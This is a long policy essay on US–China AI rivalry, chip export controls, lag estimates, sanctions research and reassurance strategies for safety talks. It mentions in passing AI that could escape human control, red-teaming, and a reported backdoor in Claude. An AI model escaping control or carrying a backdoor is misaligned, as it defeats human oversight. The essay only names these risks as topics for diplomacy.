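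Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, and it asks the government to make those models harder to build and to help export American AI. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) made much the same case to a Senate subcommittee as Anthropic's head of national security, and urged the government not to sell China H200-class chips. He added that Anthropic refuses to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China. The company loses sales under this policy, but it also has few Chinese customers to lose if relations get worse. Anthropic may still be right, but its commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell models.

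Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, argued during the summit that the pressure was already working. He wrote in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that the 2024 talks in Geneva "produced nothing because there was no leverage", and that Washington now had some. He had recently met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in China. They complained about export controls, limits on remote computing and blacklists of Chinese companies, then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competition. Beall proposed what he calls a competition floor. Above it, the United States would tighten controls and compete as hard as it could, and below it the two countries would cooperate on AI weapons and on AI that escapes human control.

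Beall's explanation of Geneva is hard to accept. Washington had been restricting advanced chips for a year and a half by then, and McGuire says the Chinese delegates spent the meeting complaining about it. So the 2024 talks failed while China was already under pressure. That pressure had grown by 2026, but other things had changed too. Washington had begun to allow some H200 sales, and in April Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems. Beall himself says Mythos made the danger real. His Chinese contacts may have wanted to talk about risk because of the controls, because of Mythos, or because relations had improved.

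One reply he heard in Beijing also counts against his optimism. When he mentioned that Washington and Moscow had built nuclear coordination over more than a decade, his counterpart answered that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This supports McGuire's claim that Beijing sees arms control as a contest. But a government that thinks agreements ruined America's last rival needs more protection against exploitation before it signs one, and a wider American lead would leave it with less protection.

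Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's reasoning in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He listed seven assumptions he thought the company had not supported, including that the next two years will decide the competition, that armies can use a new model within weeks, and that only two futures are possible. He also doubted that China would make better use of AI if its models caught up, noting that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

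Ding cares about the two-year window because it determines whether the controls do more good than harm. They may push China to build its own advanced chip industry and supply chains that Washington cannot reach. That hardly matters if AI transforms national power by 2028, but if it takes ten years or more, the controls could stop working before the period they were meant for. His joke that transformative AI is always two years away now looks less apt, because progress in 2026 has been fast, and by December tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, could cite new assessments suggesting even shorter timelines. His point about the controls still holds if the competition continues after 2028, as Anthropic itself expects when it says there is no finish line.

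Ding is also unconvinced that a large American lead is safer. He cites a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams racing to build AI can gain speed by neglecting safety. When teams know only their own progress, adding more of them makes disaster more likely if capability matters little in the race, but less likely if it matters a lot. So the number of close competitors does not by itself determine how safe a race is. Ding adds that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if hardware built into the chips proves a good way to verify an agreement. If China made all its own chips, its data centres would not contain American verification hardware. Ding allows that the controls might still be justified, but he wants their supporters to acknowledge this drawback.

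### Have the controls widened the gap?

If export controls work as McGuire expects, Chinese models should have fallen further behind since 2022, or at least be falling further behind now. Several groups estimate the lag, but they measure different things.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, and finds the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability to compare Chinese models with American ones and, in separate work, open models with closed ones. Barry applied Epoch's method to hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests on Chinese models,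 and Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Source | Comparison | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | General | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | General | About 8 months |
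| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public proprietary models | General | 93 days |

McGuire's figure of eight months matches CAISI's, which is at the high end of the 2026 estimates. Most available trends show the lag shrinking. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. AISI found a lag in hacking of six to ten months through most of 2025, and a shorter one in its latest tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a slight increase in the lag, from about three months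 in October 2025 to four in May 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record, though the newspaper is state-owned and has an interest in reporting good news.

These figures cover only released models, and American companies hold back some of their strongest systems, so the real lead may be longer. But Anthropic says that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed, and comparisons based on open models would miss those. If progress speeds up, the lag in months can also shrink while the difference in capability grows.

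They also can't show where China would be without the controls, which is the comparison Chhabra asks for. McGuire blames the short lag on loopholes. One of the largest, the renting of restricted chips abroad, stayed open until 16 November 2026, so the effects of closing it would hardly appear in models released by early December. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* at the end of November that the controls and a crackdown on distillation might push the lag to nine months, which is still only half of McGuire's lower figure.

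He gives no calculation for his figure of 18 to 24 months, but a rough one is possible. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much AI computing power as China. If computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as Epoch AI estimated for chip sales, a country with one-eleventh as much is about two years and seven months behind in hardware. A lead of 18 to 24 months in models would then be plausible if models depended mostly on hardware.

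So far, Chinese AI companies have depended on computing power much less than this proposal assumes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet in October 2026, the best GLM model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind in hacking. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* likewise describes Kimi's developer, Moonshot, as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI despite having far fewer resources.

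Anthropic attributes this partly to distillation. If that is right, Washington could widen the lead by stopping distillation as well as chip exports. tilmanr and Schaeffer also single out distillation, because they think it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to prevent. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues instead that answers from a stronger model help a new one start to reason but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. The more China's progress comes from its own researchers, the less a crackdown on distillation would add to the American lead.

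### What a frightened Beijing might do

Some evidence supports McGuire's third step. After Mythos appeared, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had set up an automatic Gatling gun. But the analyst was alarmed by something an American company had built when McGuire thought the lead was eight months. Washington did not need to hold China back any further to cause that alarm. This episode fits Acheson's idea of strength, which meant building up one's own side, better than it fits maximum pressure.

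How much Beijing has to fear also depends on how quickly the United States could use a better model. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding found that general-purpose technologies take a long time to spread through an economy, and that electricity took decades to change armies. If AI follows this pattern, a two-year lead in models will not become a two-year lead in weapons, and Beijing can wait. Hacking is the most likely exception, since a model that finds software flaws is useful immediately. But such a model also helps defenders. Firefox's developers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025.

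Fear can also make a government try harder to catch up. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, a far greater advantage than McGuire hopes for in AI. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. The Soviet Union went on to reject the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and it tested its first bomb in 1949. In January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the first Taiwan Strait crisis, China's leaders decided to build their own bomb, which they tested in 1964. The first treaties to limit Soviet and American strategic weapons came only in 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal.

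Supporters of the controls reasonably answer that China's crash programme in chips began long before the controls did. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its industrial plan Made in China 2025 and its national chip fund years before October 2022, and that China still can't make the most advanced chips in quantity. An analysis it cites projects that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. (McGuire's 2 per cent for 2026 compares China with all American firms.) A chip programme that takes as long as China's bomb programme did would succeed too late if the next few years are decisive.

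Beijing could respond faster by stepping up espionage or letting its laboratories release models with less testing. It might also sabotage American AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which saw a rival about to dominate AI would probably sabotage the rival's projects, by hacking or even by striking data centres. They thought this threat might keep both sides cautious. For McGuire's plan it is mostly a danger, because the plan depends on convincing Beijing that the United States is getting too far ahead to catch.

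### Why would the leader keep its word?

McGuire needs Beijing to believe that the United States will accept limits and keep to them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why this is difficult, calling it a commitment problem. Both sides lose something by fighting, so two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. But if one of them will be much stronger later, nothing may stop it from demanding better terms then. The other state knows this, so even a sincere promise may do little to reassure it, and it may prefer to fight while it still can.

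He found the same difficulty when two states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared that the islands would strengthen his position to demand more. Computing power is similar. If China agreed to cap its data centres, it would be in a weaker position the next time Washington wanted something.

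McGuire's fifth step makes the problem worse. Suppose a government that has signed an agreement complies if

d·r ≥ g

where d is the chance that the other side detects cheating, r the harm from its reprisal and g the gain from cheating. Take invented values of d = 0.5, r = 6 and g = 2 for both countries. The expected punishment is 3, more than the gain, so both comply. Now let the American lead grow. Washington becomes better at detecting Chinese cheating and can punish it harder, with d = 0.8 and r = 8, so China faces an expected punishment of 6.4. China becomes worse at both. If d falls to 0.3 and r to 3 for American cheating, the United States faces a punishment of only 0.9 and gains by breaking the agreement. Beijing can foresee this before it signs, so q falls again.

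McGuire also says that no agreement could be verified at present. Better American models would therefore have to make it possible to detect cheating. He doesn't explain how, but one obvious way is to use them to break into Chinese networks. A model that could do this to check a data centre could probably also sabotage it, so the ability that deters China from cheating would also increase its losses if Washington turned out to be hostile.

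The commitment problem is smaller where Washington would want the limit anyway. If American leaders believe that an AI system could escape their own control, they have a reason to keep certain precautions even when China can't punish them for dropping them. Beall's short list of shared dangers is promising for this reason. It is much less clear that the United States would keep to a general cap on its most capable models if it were two years ahead and breaking the cap would preserve that lead. The leading country could also make its promise more credible by giving up something it could not quickly get back, as the United States did in 1922 when it agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. China's ability to cut off rare earths may help too, since it lets Beijing punish a broken promise without matching American AI.

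### How often economic pressure works

Studies of sanctions offer a rough guide to how often economic pressure changes a government's policy. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott assembled the best-known collection of cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each case from one to four on how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to nine or more. The third edition (2007), written with Barbara Oegg, classed 70 of 204 cases, or 34 per cent, as successes.

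The success rate depended on the goal. The sender succeeded in 22 of 43 cases when it wanted a modest change of policy, 10 of 33 when it wanted a major change, and 9 of 29 when it wanted to weaken the target's military. On these figures, an incident channel is a much better prospect than verified limits on AI development, which would be a major change.

Robert Pape thought even these rates were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the second edition and accepted only five, which lowered the success rate to about 4 per cent. Of the rest, he judged that the use of force had settled 18, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were trade disputes rather than sanctions, and that three were unclear. Elliott replied that Pape had tested whether sanctions could replace force, while she and her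 colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result. McGuire's argument requires only a contribution, since he expects fear of American AI to account for much of the change in Chinese policy. But Pape's objection is a reason to be cautious about crediting chip controls with a change that has several other possible causes.

Daniel Drezner's findings are the most relevant to China. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), he used a game-theory model, statistical tests on the Hufbauer data, and case studies, including Russia's pressure on other former Soviet republics. He found that governments impose sanctions most readily on adversaries but get larger concessions from allies. A country that expects more conflict with the sender will endure a lot to avoid conceding, because it worries that a concession will strengthen its opponent and invite further demands. An ally has less reason to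 worry about this. South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plutonium-extraction plant in 1976 after pressure from Washington, whereas North Korea proved much harder to coerce over its nuclear programme.

In Drezner's model, an adversary may still concede something if the sanctions hurt it badly and hurt the sender little. This gives some support to maximum pressure, because losing access to American chips hurts Chinese developers more than losing Chinese customers hurts the United States. But these studies mostly concern conditional pressure. Beijing could not end McGuire's controls by accepting limits on AI, and an open-ended campaign to hold China back would give it strong reason to expect more conflict.

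## Proposals to reassure Beijing, with or without chips

Drezner found that adversaries resist pressure because they expect a concession to invite more of it, so Washington could try to change that expectation. In 2026, commentators made three proposals for doing so, which are often conflated in the American debate. Sebastian Mallaby would consider trading chip controls for a safety agreement. Paul Triolo and the Chinese scholar Xiao Qian want more care over timing and language. Catherine Thorbecke and several writers at the Carnegie Endowment and Brookings would keep the chip dispute out of the safety talks.

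### Trading chips for a safety agreement

Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, used to support the controls, and in January 2023 he thought they might keep the most advanced AI out of Chinese hands. By 2026 Chinese models were, on his estimate, only six months behind, and an eight-day book tour of China gave him further doubts. In The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026), he recalled about 30 conversations there and his surprise that people raised AI safety before he did. Friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect indifference. He admits the sample was small, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

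Mallaby separates the danger that China might use powerful AI against the United States from the danger that criminals or terrorists might get hold of it. Chip controls address only the first. For the second, he wants something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the American and Chinese governments would review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. Nobody can switch off a model that a hacker has downloaded, whereas Anthropic could cut off a hacker who was using Claude to attack Mexican systems. Mallaby thinks other countries would have to comply, since none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

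He would consider offering looser chip controls as a "sweetener" to get such a deal. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and doubts that anyone subjected to them could see them differently. But he told The Wire China that he wouldn't give them up unilaterally, and he thinks talks could start with the controls in place.

McGuire argued with him about this on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. McGuire said that no government wants terrorists to have a model that designs biological weapons, so Washington doesn't need to offer Beijing anything in return for helping to prevent it. He also pointed out that China joined the NPT in 1992, more than two decades after other countries had agreed on it.

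McGuire's answer works for biological weapons but less well for open weights. Chinese companies have used open models to spread their technology at home and abroad, so giving them up would be a sacrifice, and Beijing might well want something in return. Washington might also be making a concession to get a decision China was about to make anyway. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that he wasn't sure how much longer it could keep its models open. Mallaby worries that Beijing would restrict dangerous models at home and still let companies export them.

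If the controls only slow China "a bit", as he says, lifting them is worth only a bit to Beijing, and probably not enough for it to accept verified limits on development in return.

### Timing and language

In its paper, Anthropic said it expected a longer American lead to help safety talks with Chinese experts. Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objected that the company hadn't explained how those talks would continue despite the diplomatic damage from tighter controls, according to Domino Theory. He wrote that a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

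The paper caused offence. Anthropic released it on 14 May, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called it "inexplicably ill-timed". Yet Beijing confirmed the AI dialogue five days after the paper came out. This is a weak test of Triolo's prediction, which was about a national strategy rather than one company's actions.

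Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has given more specific advice. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published in May, Xiao (2026) asked Washington for a "shift in mindset", which is hard to act on. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September, Xiao (2026) recommended that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, stop describing every advance in AI as a move in a strategic rivalry, and let researchers meet without fear of losing a visa later because of it. None of these steps requires Washington to lift an existing control.

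Xiao was worried about a run of reprisals that summer. After the release of Kimi K3, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally. Xiao also criticised her own side, saying that Beijing had not stated publicly what it wanted from the dialogue, so most of the proposed agenda was coming from the United States.

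She thought the two governments should begin with emergency contact points between agencies and build up to formal crisis channels. Both have a staffing problem, because the people who understand advanced models mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the authority to act in a crisis. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to the AI incident channel, which is close to what she had proposed.

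Washington has not followed Xiao's advice on timing. It announced the November rule on overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen summit, much as it had announced the Hong Kong sanctions just before the Anchorage talks. Trump and Xi still met, so Chinese leaders evidently do not require such restraint before they agree to meet. Xiao's claim, however, was about whether technical talks make progress once they start.

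### Keeping chips out of the talks

In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) argued for keeping safety talks separate from the rest of the economic contest. She opposes trading chip access or tariff truces for promises about AI risk. She wants mutual visibility, in which each government knows what the other fears and how it is responding. Without that, she expects each to assume that the other has abandoned safety to go faster, and to use that assumption as an excuse to do the same.

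*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), from Carnegie, rejects outright the idea of trading chips for safety. Singer wants a narrow conversation about how to test models for extreme risks, including how to do red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before the public can. He thinks Chinese laboratories now have something to contribute. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

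At Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander propose an even more limited dialogue than Triolo does, an exchange of methods with no treaty or shared norms. Triolo hopes to define red lines on hacking, biosecurity and the theft of models, but MacCarthy and Schonander consider that too ambitious until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. They would also bar American negotiators from using the talks to hold back Chinese models or press China on open weights. That restriction is a form of reassurance, and it rules out the main thing Mallaby wants to negotiate.

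Past experience gives some support to insulating AI talks from other disputes. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren write that US–China dialogues on shared risks can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes.

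Kimmel's experience also shows why insulation is difficult. Singer says the Chinese delegates went to Geneva in 2024 hoping to get export controls lifted. Taking chips off the agenda doesn't make Beijing care less about them, and Chinese officials would have to give up their best opportunity to complain. They might accept that for an exchange of testing methods, which requires little of them, but would be much less likely to do so for inspections or an end to open weights. Much of the disagreement between Mallaby and the Carnegie and Brookings papers is therefore about how much to ask of China.

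### Osgood's small steps

The best-known theory of how to calm a rival without a treaty comes from Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. His *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960) gave the strategy its name, usually shortened to GRIT. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), he saw the Cold War as a spiral in which each side copied the other's threats, and he thought they might copy conciliatory moves as well.

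Under GRIT, one side announces a small conciliatory step, then takes it without waiting for a deal. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger, as Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains. Otherwise, the steps stay small or stop. Osgood also wanted the steps to be of different types, so that progress did not depend on one issue.

President John F. Kennedy came close to trying this. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. He knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*. The partial test ban followed within two months, and then an agreement at the United Nations to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, describes a series of reciprocal steps that the two governments discussed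 informally but did not negotiate in detail or verify. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". In *Just GRIT and Bear It*, Bidgood finds the same approach under President George H. W. Bush, who announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in September 1991, and Gorbachev announced his own a week later.

Supporters of strength can cite both cases as evidence for their view. Kennedy acted eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and Bush acted while the Soviet Union was falling apart. Kennedy's step was also unusually easy to verify and reverse, because each side could detect an atmospheric test from outside the other's territory and could resume its own tests if the other cheated.

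### Kydd's costly signals

Osgood explained how to start reassuring a rival, but not why a suspicious government should believe the reassurance. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to run greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. The right step is too risky for an untrustworthy state to imitate, but leaves a trustworthy state able to survive if the other side takes advantage of it.

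*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out his model as a two-round game. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile. If both cooperate, a benign player gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 1 if benign and 2 if hostile. A player who cooperates while the other defects loses 1, whether benign or hostile, and if both defect, both get 0. The first round is worth α times as much as the second, so players can use it to test each other before the more important second round.

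Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other is benign, and expects only benign players to cooperate at the start.

- A benign player who cooperates can expect α(¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1) = −0.25α in the first round. It also expects ¼ × 2 = 0.5 in the second, because two benign players will have recognised each other. Defecting brings 0.25α and nothing later. Cooperating is better if α is below 1.
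- A hostile player who defects gets 0.5α and nothing later. Pretending to be benign brings −0.5α at first and 0.5 later, when it exploits the other's trust. Pretending doesn't pay if α is above 0.5.

The opening step therefore has to be worth at least half as much as the main business, but no more than the main business itself. More generally, for any level of trust t below one-half, the step has to be worth between 2t and 2t/(1−2t) times the value of the main business. At t = 0.1, that range is only 0.2 to 0.25. In theory there is always a step that works, but between very suspicious rivals it has to be small and almost exactly the right size.

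When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, benign players did recognise each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust did more damage. Governments may not do better, since nobody can tell them the value of α.

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) adds that reassuring a rival is generally harder than convincing it that one will fight. A state that is gaining power has reasons to behave well until it is stronger, so a rival can learn little about its plans from its restraint today. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reassure Beijing while widening the American lead. A rival may also be unable to tell which interest motivates a friendly act.

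### Four steps that Washington could take

Washington could follow Osgood's rules in selling H200-class chips by announcing a batch, delivering it and waiting for a response before allowing another. But the sale would be a weak signal of good intentions, because a government that wanted to dominate China might also sell the chips, for the money or to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. The payment that Trump attached to the H200 sales makes such motives easy to suspect. China also may not want the chips. Fudan University analysts noted that Trump said in May that Beijing had chosen not to approve purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

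Offering more advanced chips would send a stronger signal, but it would also be more dangerous if Beijing took them and gave nothing in return. McGuire roughly estimates that even the H200 sales could supply about as much computing power as China produces domestically in a year, depending on how many it ordered.

Pausing new controls before a round of talks fits Osgood's approach better. It is small and public, and Washington can easily repeat it or stop. For the same reason it fails Kydd's test, since a government planning a new control can wait until the talks are over. In the invented example from earlier, a new chip control reduced Beijing's belief in American sincerity to 31 per cent, below the 43 per cent or so it needed to accept the agreement. One step would make up the difference if a sincere American government were 1.7 times as likely to take it as one seeking dominance. If a sincere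 government is only 1.1 times as likely to pause, Washington would need six pauses. Even that assumes Beijing learns something new from each pause, when a deceptive government could easily plan all six in advance. The main benefit of a pause is that it avoids damaging trust further just before a meeting.

Sharing safety methods can start small and grow, and it has precedents. McGuire himself mentions that Washington quietly cooperated with Moscow on permissive action links, the coded locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon. MacCarthy's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites joint work on ways to verify arms control, including satellite monitoring and inspection techniques.

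Sharing is again a weak signal of good intentions, because even a hostile American government would prefer that Chinese models didn't help terrorists. But Washington benefits from safer Chinese models whether or not sharing makes Beijing trust it more. Singer would withhold the prompts that developers use to make a model reveal sensitive data, as well as specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could itself increase the danger. The exchange would also have to go both ways. A Chinese expert quoted in *China, US Launch AI Dialogue* welcomes exchanges on incident reports and red-teaming, but says that China won't be "folded passively" into assessment frameworks that the United States defines alone.

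Letting Chinese inspectors into American laboratories would be by far the most convincing step, because a government secretly racing for dominance would have a great deal to hide. But a sincere government also has secrets, and if an inspector stole a model's weights or learned how a company trains its models, Washington could not undo the loss. Inspection therefore fails both tests as an opening move. It might pass them later if the two sides began with something modest, such as counting the chips in one data centre. Singer wants the government to work closely with AI companies to protect trade secrets even when preparing an exchange of testing methods, and this cooperation would be far more important for inspections.

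### Pocketed concessions and broken promises

McGuire expects Beijing to treat any American desire for talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap. Osgood would stop if the other side didn't respond, so an early disappointment would do little harm. But this requires a response that Washington can observe, and much safety work isn't visible to outsiders. Washington could instead ask for something it can count, such as how many developers publish safety test results. Over the past year, only five of China's ten leading developers reported such results alongside any release, according to Concordia AI figures cited by Thorbecke. A rise to nine after an American step would be some evidence of reciprocity. It would not rule out a patient exploiter, who in Kydd's model cooperates while the stakes are low and defects when they rise.

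Chips are especially difficult to offer because Washington can't take them back. McGuire warns in the Council on Foreign Relations debate that if Washington stopped exports after a betrayal, China would keep using the chips it already had, and the cut-off would take a few years to have much effect. The chips would become less important in the meantime. If computing power keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, then in two years a batch sold today will be about a sixth as large relative to new sales as it is now. Washington could instead rent China computing power in American data centres and turn it off if necessary. McGuire accepts that this would give more control, but thinks AI has become too powerful to leave such access open. Mallaby doubts that American companies could even tell which accounts were Chinese.

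Beijing has its own reason to distrust a chip deal. American export controls on China have "oscillated from one extreme to the other", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The Trump administration alone blocked Nvidia's H20 chip and allowed it again within a few months. Congress could also undo a president's promise. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export control bills in April 2026. A change of the party in power might not remove this uncertainty either, since Semafor found that opinion on AI talks with China doesn't divide neatly along party lines.

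Washington can't recall chips once they are delivered, which makes them a risk for the United States but also the one part of the bargain that a later president can't take away from China. A licence to rent computing power can be revoked, so it is safer for Washington but worth less to Beijing. The two sides could follow Jervis's advice to break up large bargains by exchanging small batches of chips for small, checkable safety measures. Insulating safety cooperation from chip policy avoids the problem, because the two sides can keep exchanging testing methods whatever Congress does about chips, provided Beijing is willing.

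Reassurance might also encourage Beijing to wait. If Washington held off new controls for as long as talks continued, Chinese negotiators would have a reason to prolong the talks, and if they expected looser controls next year, they would have less reason to settle this year. A pause with a fixed end date would reduce the incentive to prolong talks, and so would regularly scheduled meetings that neither side could use as a reward. The hope of looser controls is harder to remove, because offering to trade controls shows that they are negotiable. Mallaby responds that waiting is dangerous too. In May he expected Chinese laboratories to have technology like Mythos within about six months, and if they release it with open weights, no later agreement can recall it.

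## Missile and nuclear export bargaining in the 1990s

The United States has traded technology for Chinese security commitments before. Several times between 1991 and 2000, it restricted or threatened to restrict exports to China because Chinese companies had sold missile or nuclear technology to Pakistan and Iran. It relented when China promised to stop the sales. Unlike today's chip controls, this pressure was mostly conditional on China's behavior. Most of the dates in the table come from *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2012), a report for Congress.

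| Period | Chinese exports in dispute | American pressure | American offer | Chinese commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | M-11 missile technology to Pakistan | Sanctions in June 1991 on satellites, supercomputers and missile technology | Waiver on 23 March 1992 | To follow international missile export guidelines (November 1991 and February 1992) |
| 1993–94 | More M-11 equipment to Pakistan | Sanctions on 24 August 1993, covering some satellites | Waiver in November 1994 | No exports of larger ground-to-ground missiles (4 October 1994) |
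| 1996 | Ring magnets to Pakistan | Threat of sanctions and a pause in export finance | No sanctions (10 May) | No help to nuclear sites without international inspection (11 May) |
| 1997–98 | Nuclear technology to Iran | Refusal to put a 1985 nuclear trade agreement into effect | Agreement in effect from March 1998 | No new nuclear cooperation with Iran (October 1997) |
| 2000 | Missiles to Pakistan, missile parts to Pakistan and Iran | Freeze on satellite licences from February | Waiver and new licensing from 21 November | No help with nuclear-capable missiles, and published export controls |

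### Three promises about missiles

The M-11 is a short-range missile that can carry a 500-kilogram warhead 300 kilometres. Those figures are the threshold in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary export guidelines from 1987. China did not belong to the regime, but American law required sanctions on foreign companies that sold such missiles, or parts for them, to countries outside it.

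Satellites gave Washington useful leverage. From 1988 it allowed American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets. Washington also sanctioned the Chinese company that launched them, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, over missiles. Blocking satellites therefore took business away from the industry that was selling the missiles.

Washington imposed sanctions in June 1991, and Beijing first promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) guidelines that November. Washington lifted the sanctions in March 1992. In November 1992 China delivered 34 complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center.

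The missile delivery after the waiver looks like what the deterrence model predicts when pressure eases. But in September, between the waiver and the delivery, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Beijing then pulled out of talks on arms control in the Middle East, and the missile delivery could have been further retaliation, as the spiral model would suggest. The 2015 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* offers a third reading, that Beijing had probably already planned the delivery and would have gone ahead without the F-16 sale. In that case, Beijing either never meant to keep its promise or did not think it covered existing deals.

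The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993. It told Beijing that it could waive them in return for a comprehensive agreement on missiles, but negotiations began only in September 1994, according to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994). The sanctions were due to last two years, and Washington waived them after 15 months, so Beijing's concession shortened them by only about nine months.

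The order of the exchange favoured China too, because Washington had to lift the sanctions before the Chinese export ban began. In return, Beijing accepted stricter limits than the MTCR required. Under the MTCR guidelines, governments should refuse such exports by default, whereas China agreed to a complete ban on exporting ground-to-ground missiles above the threshold. It also agreed that the ban covered any missile capable of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, so a seller could no longer avoid it by advertising a slightly shorter range.

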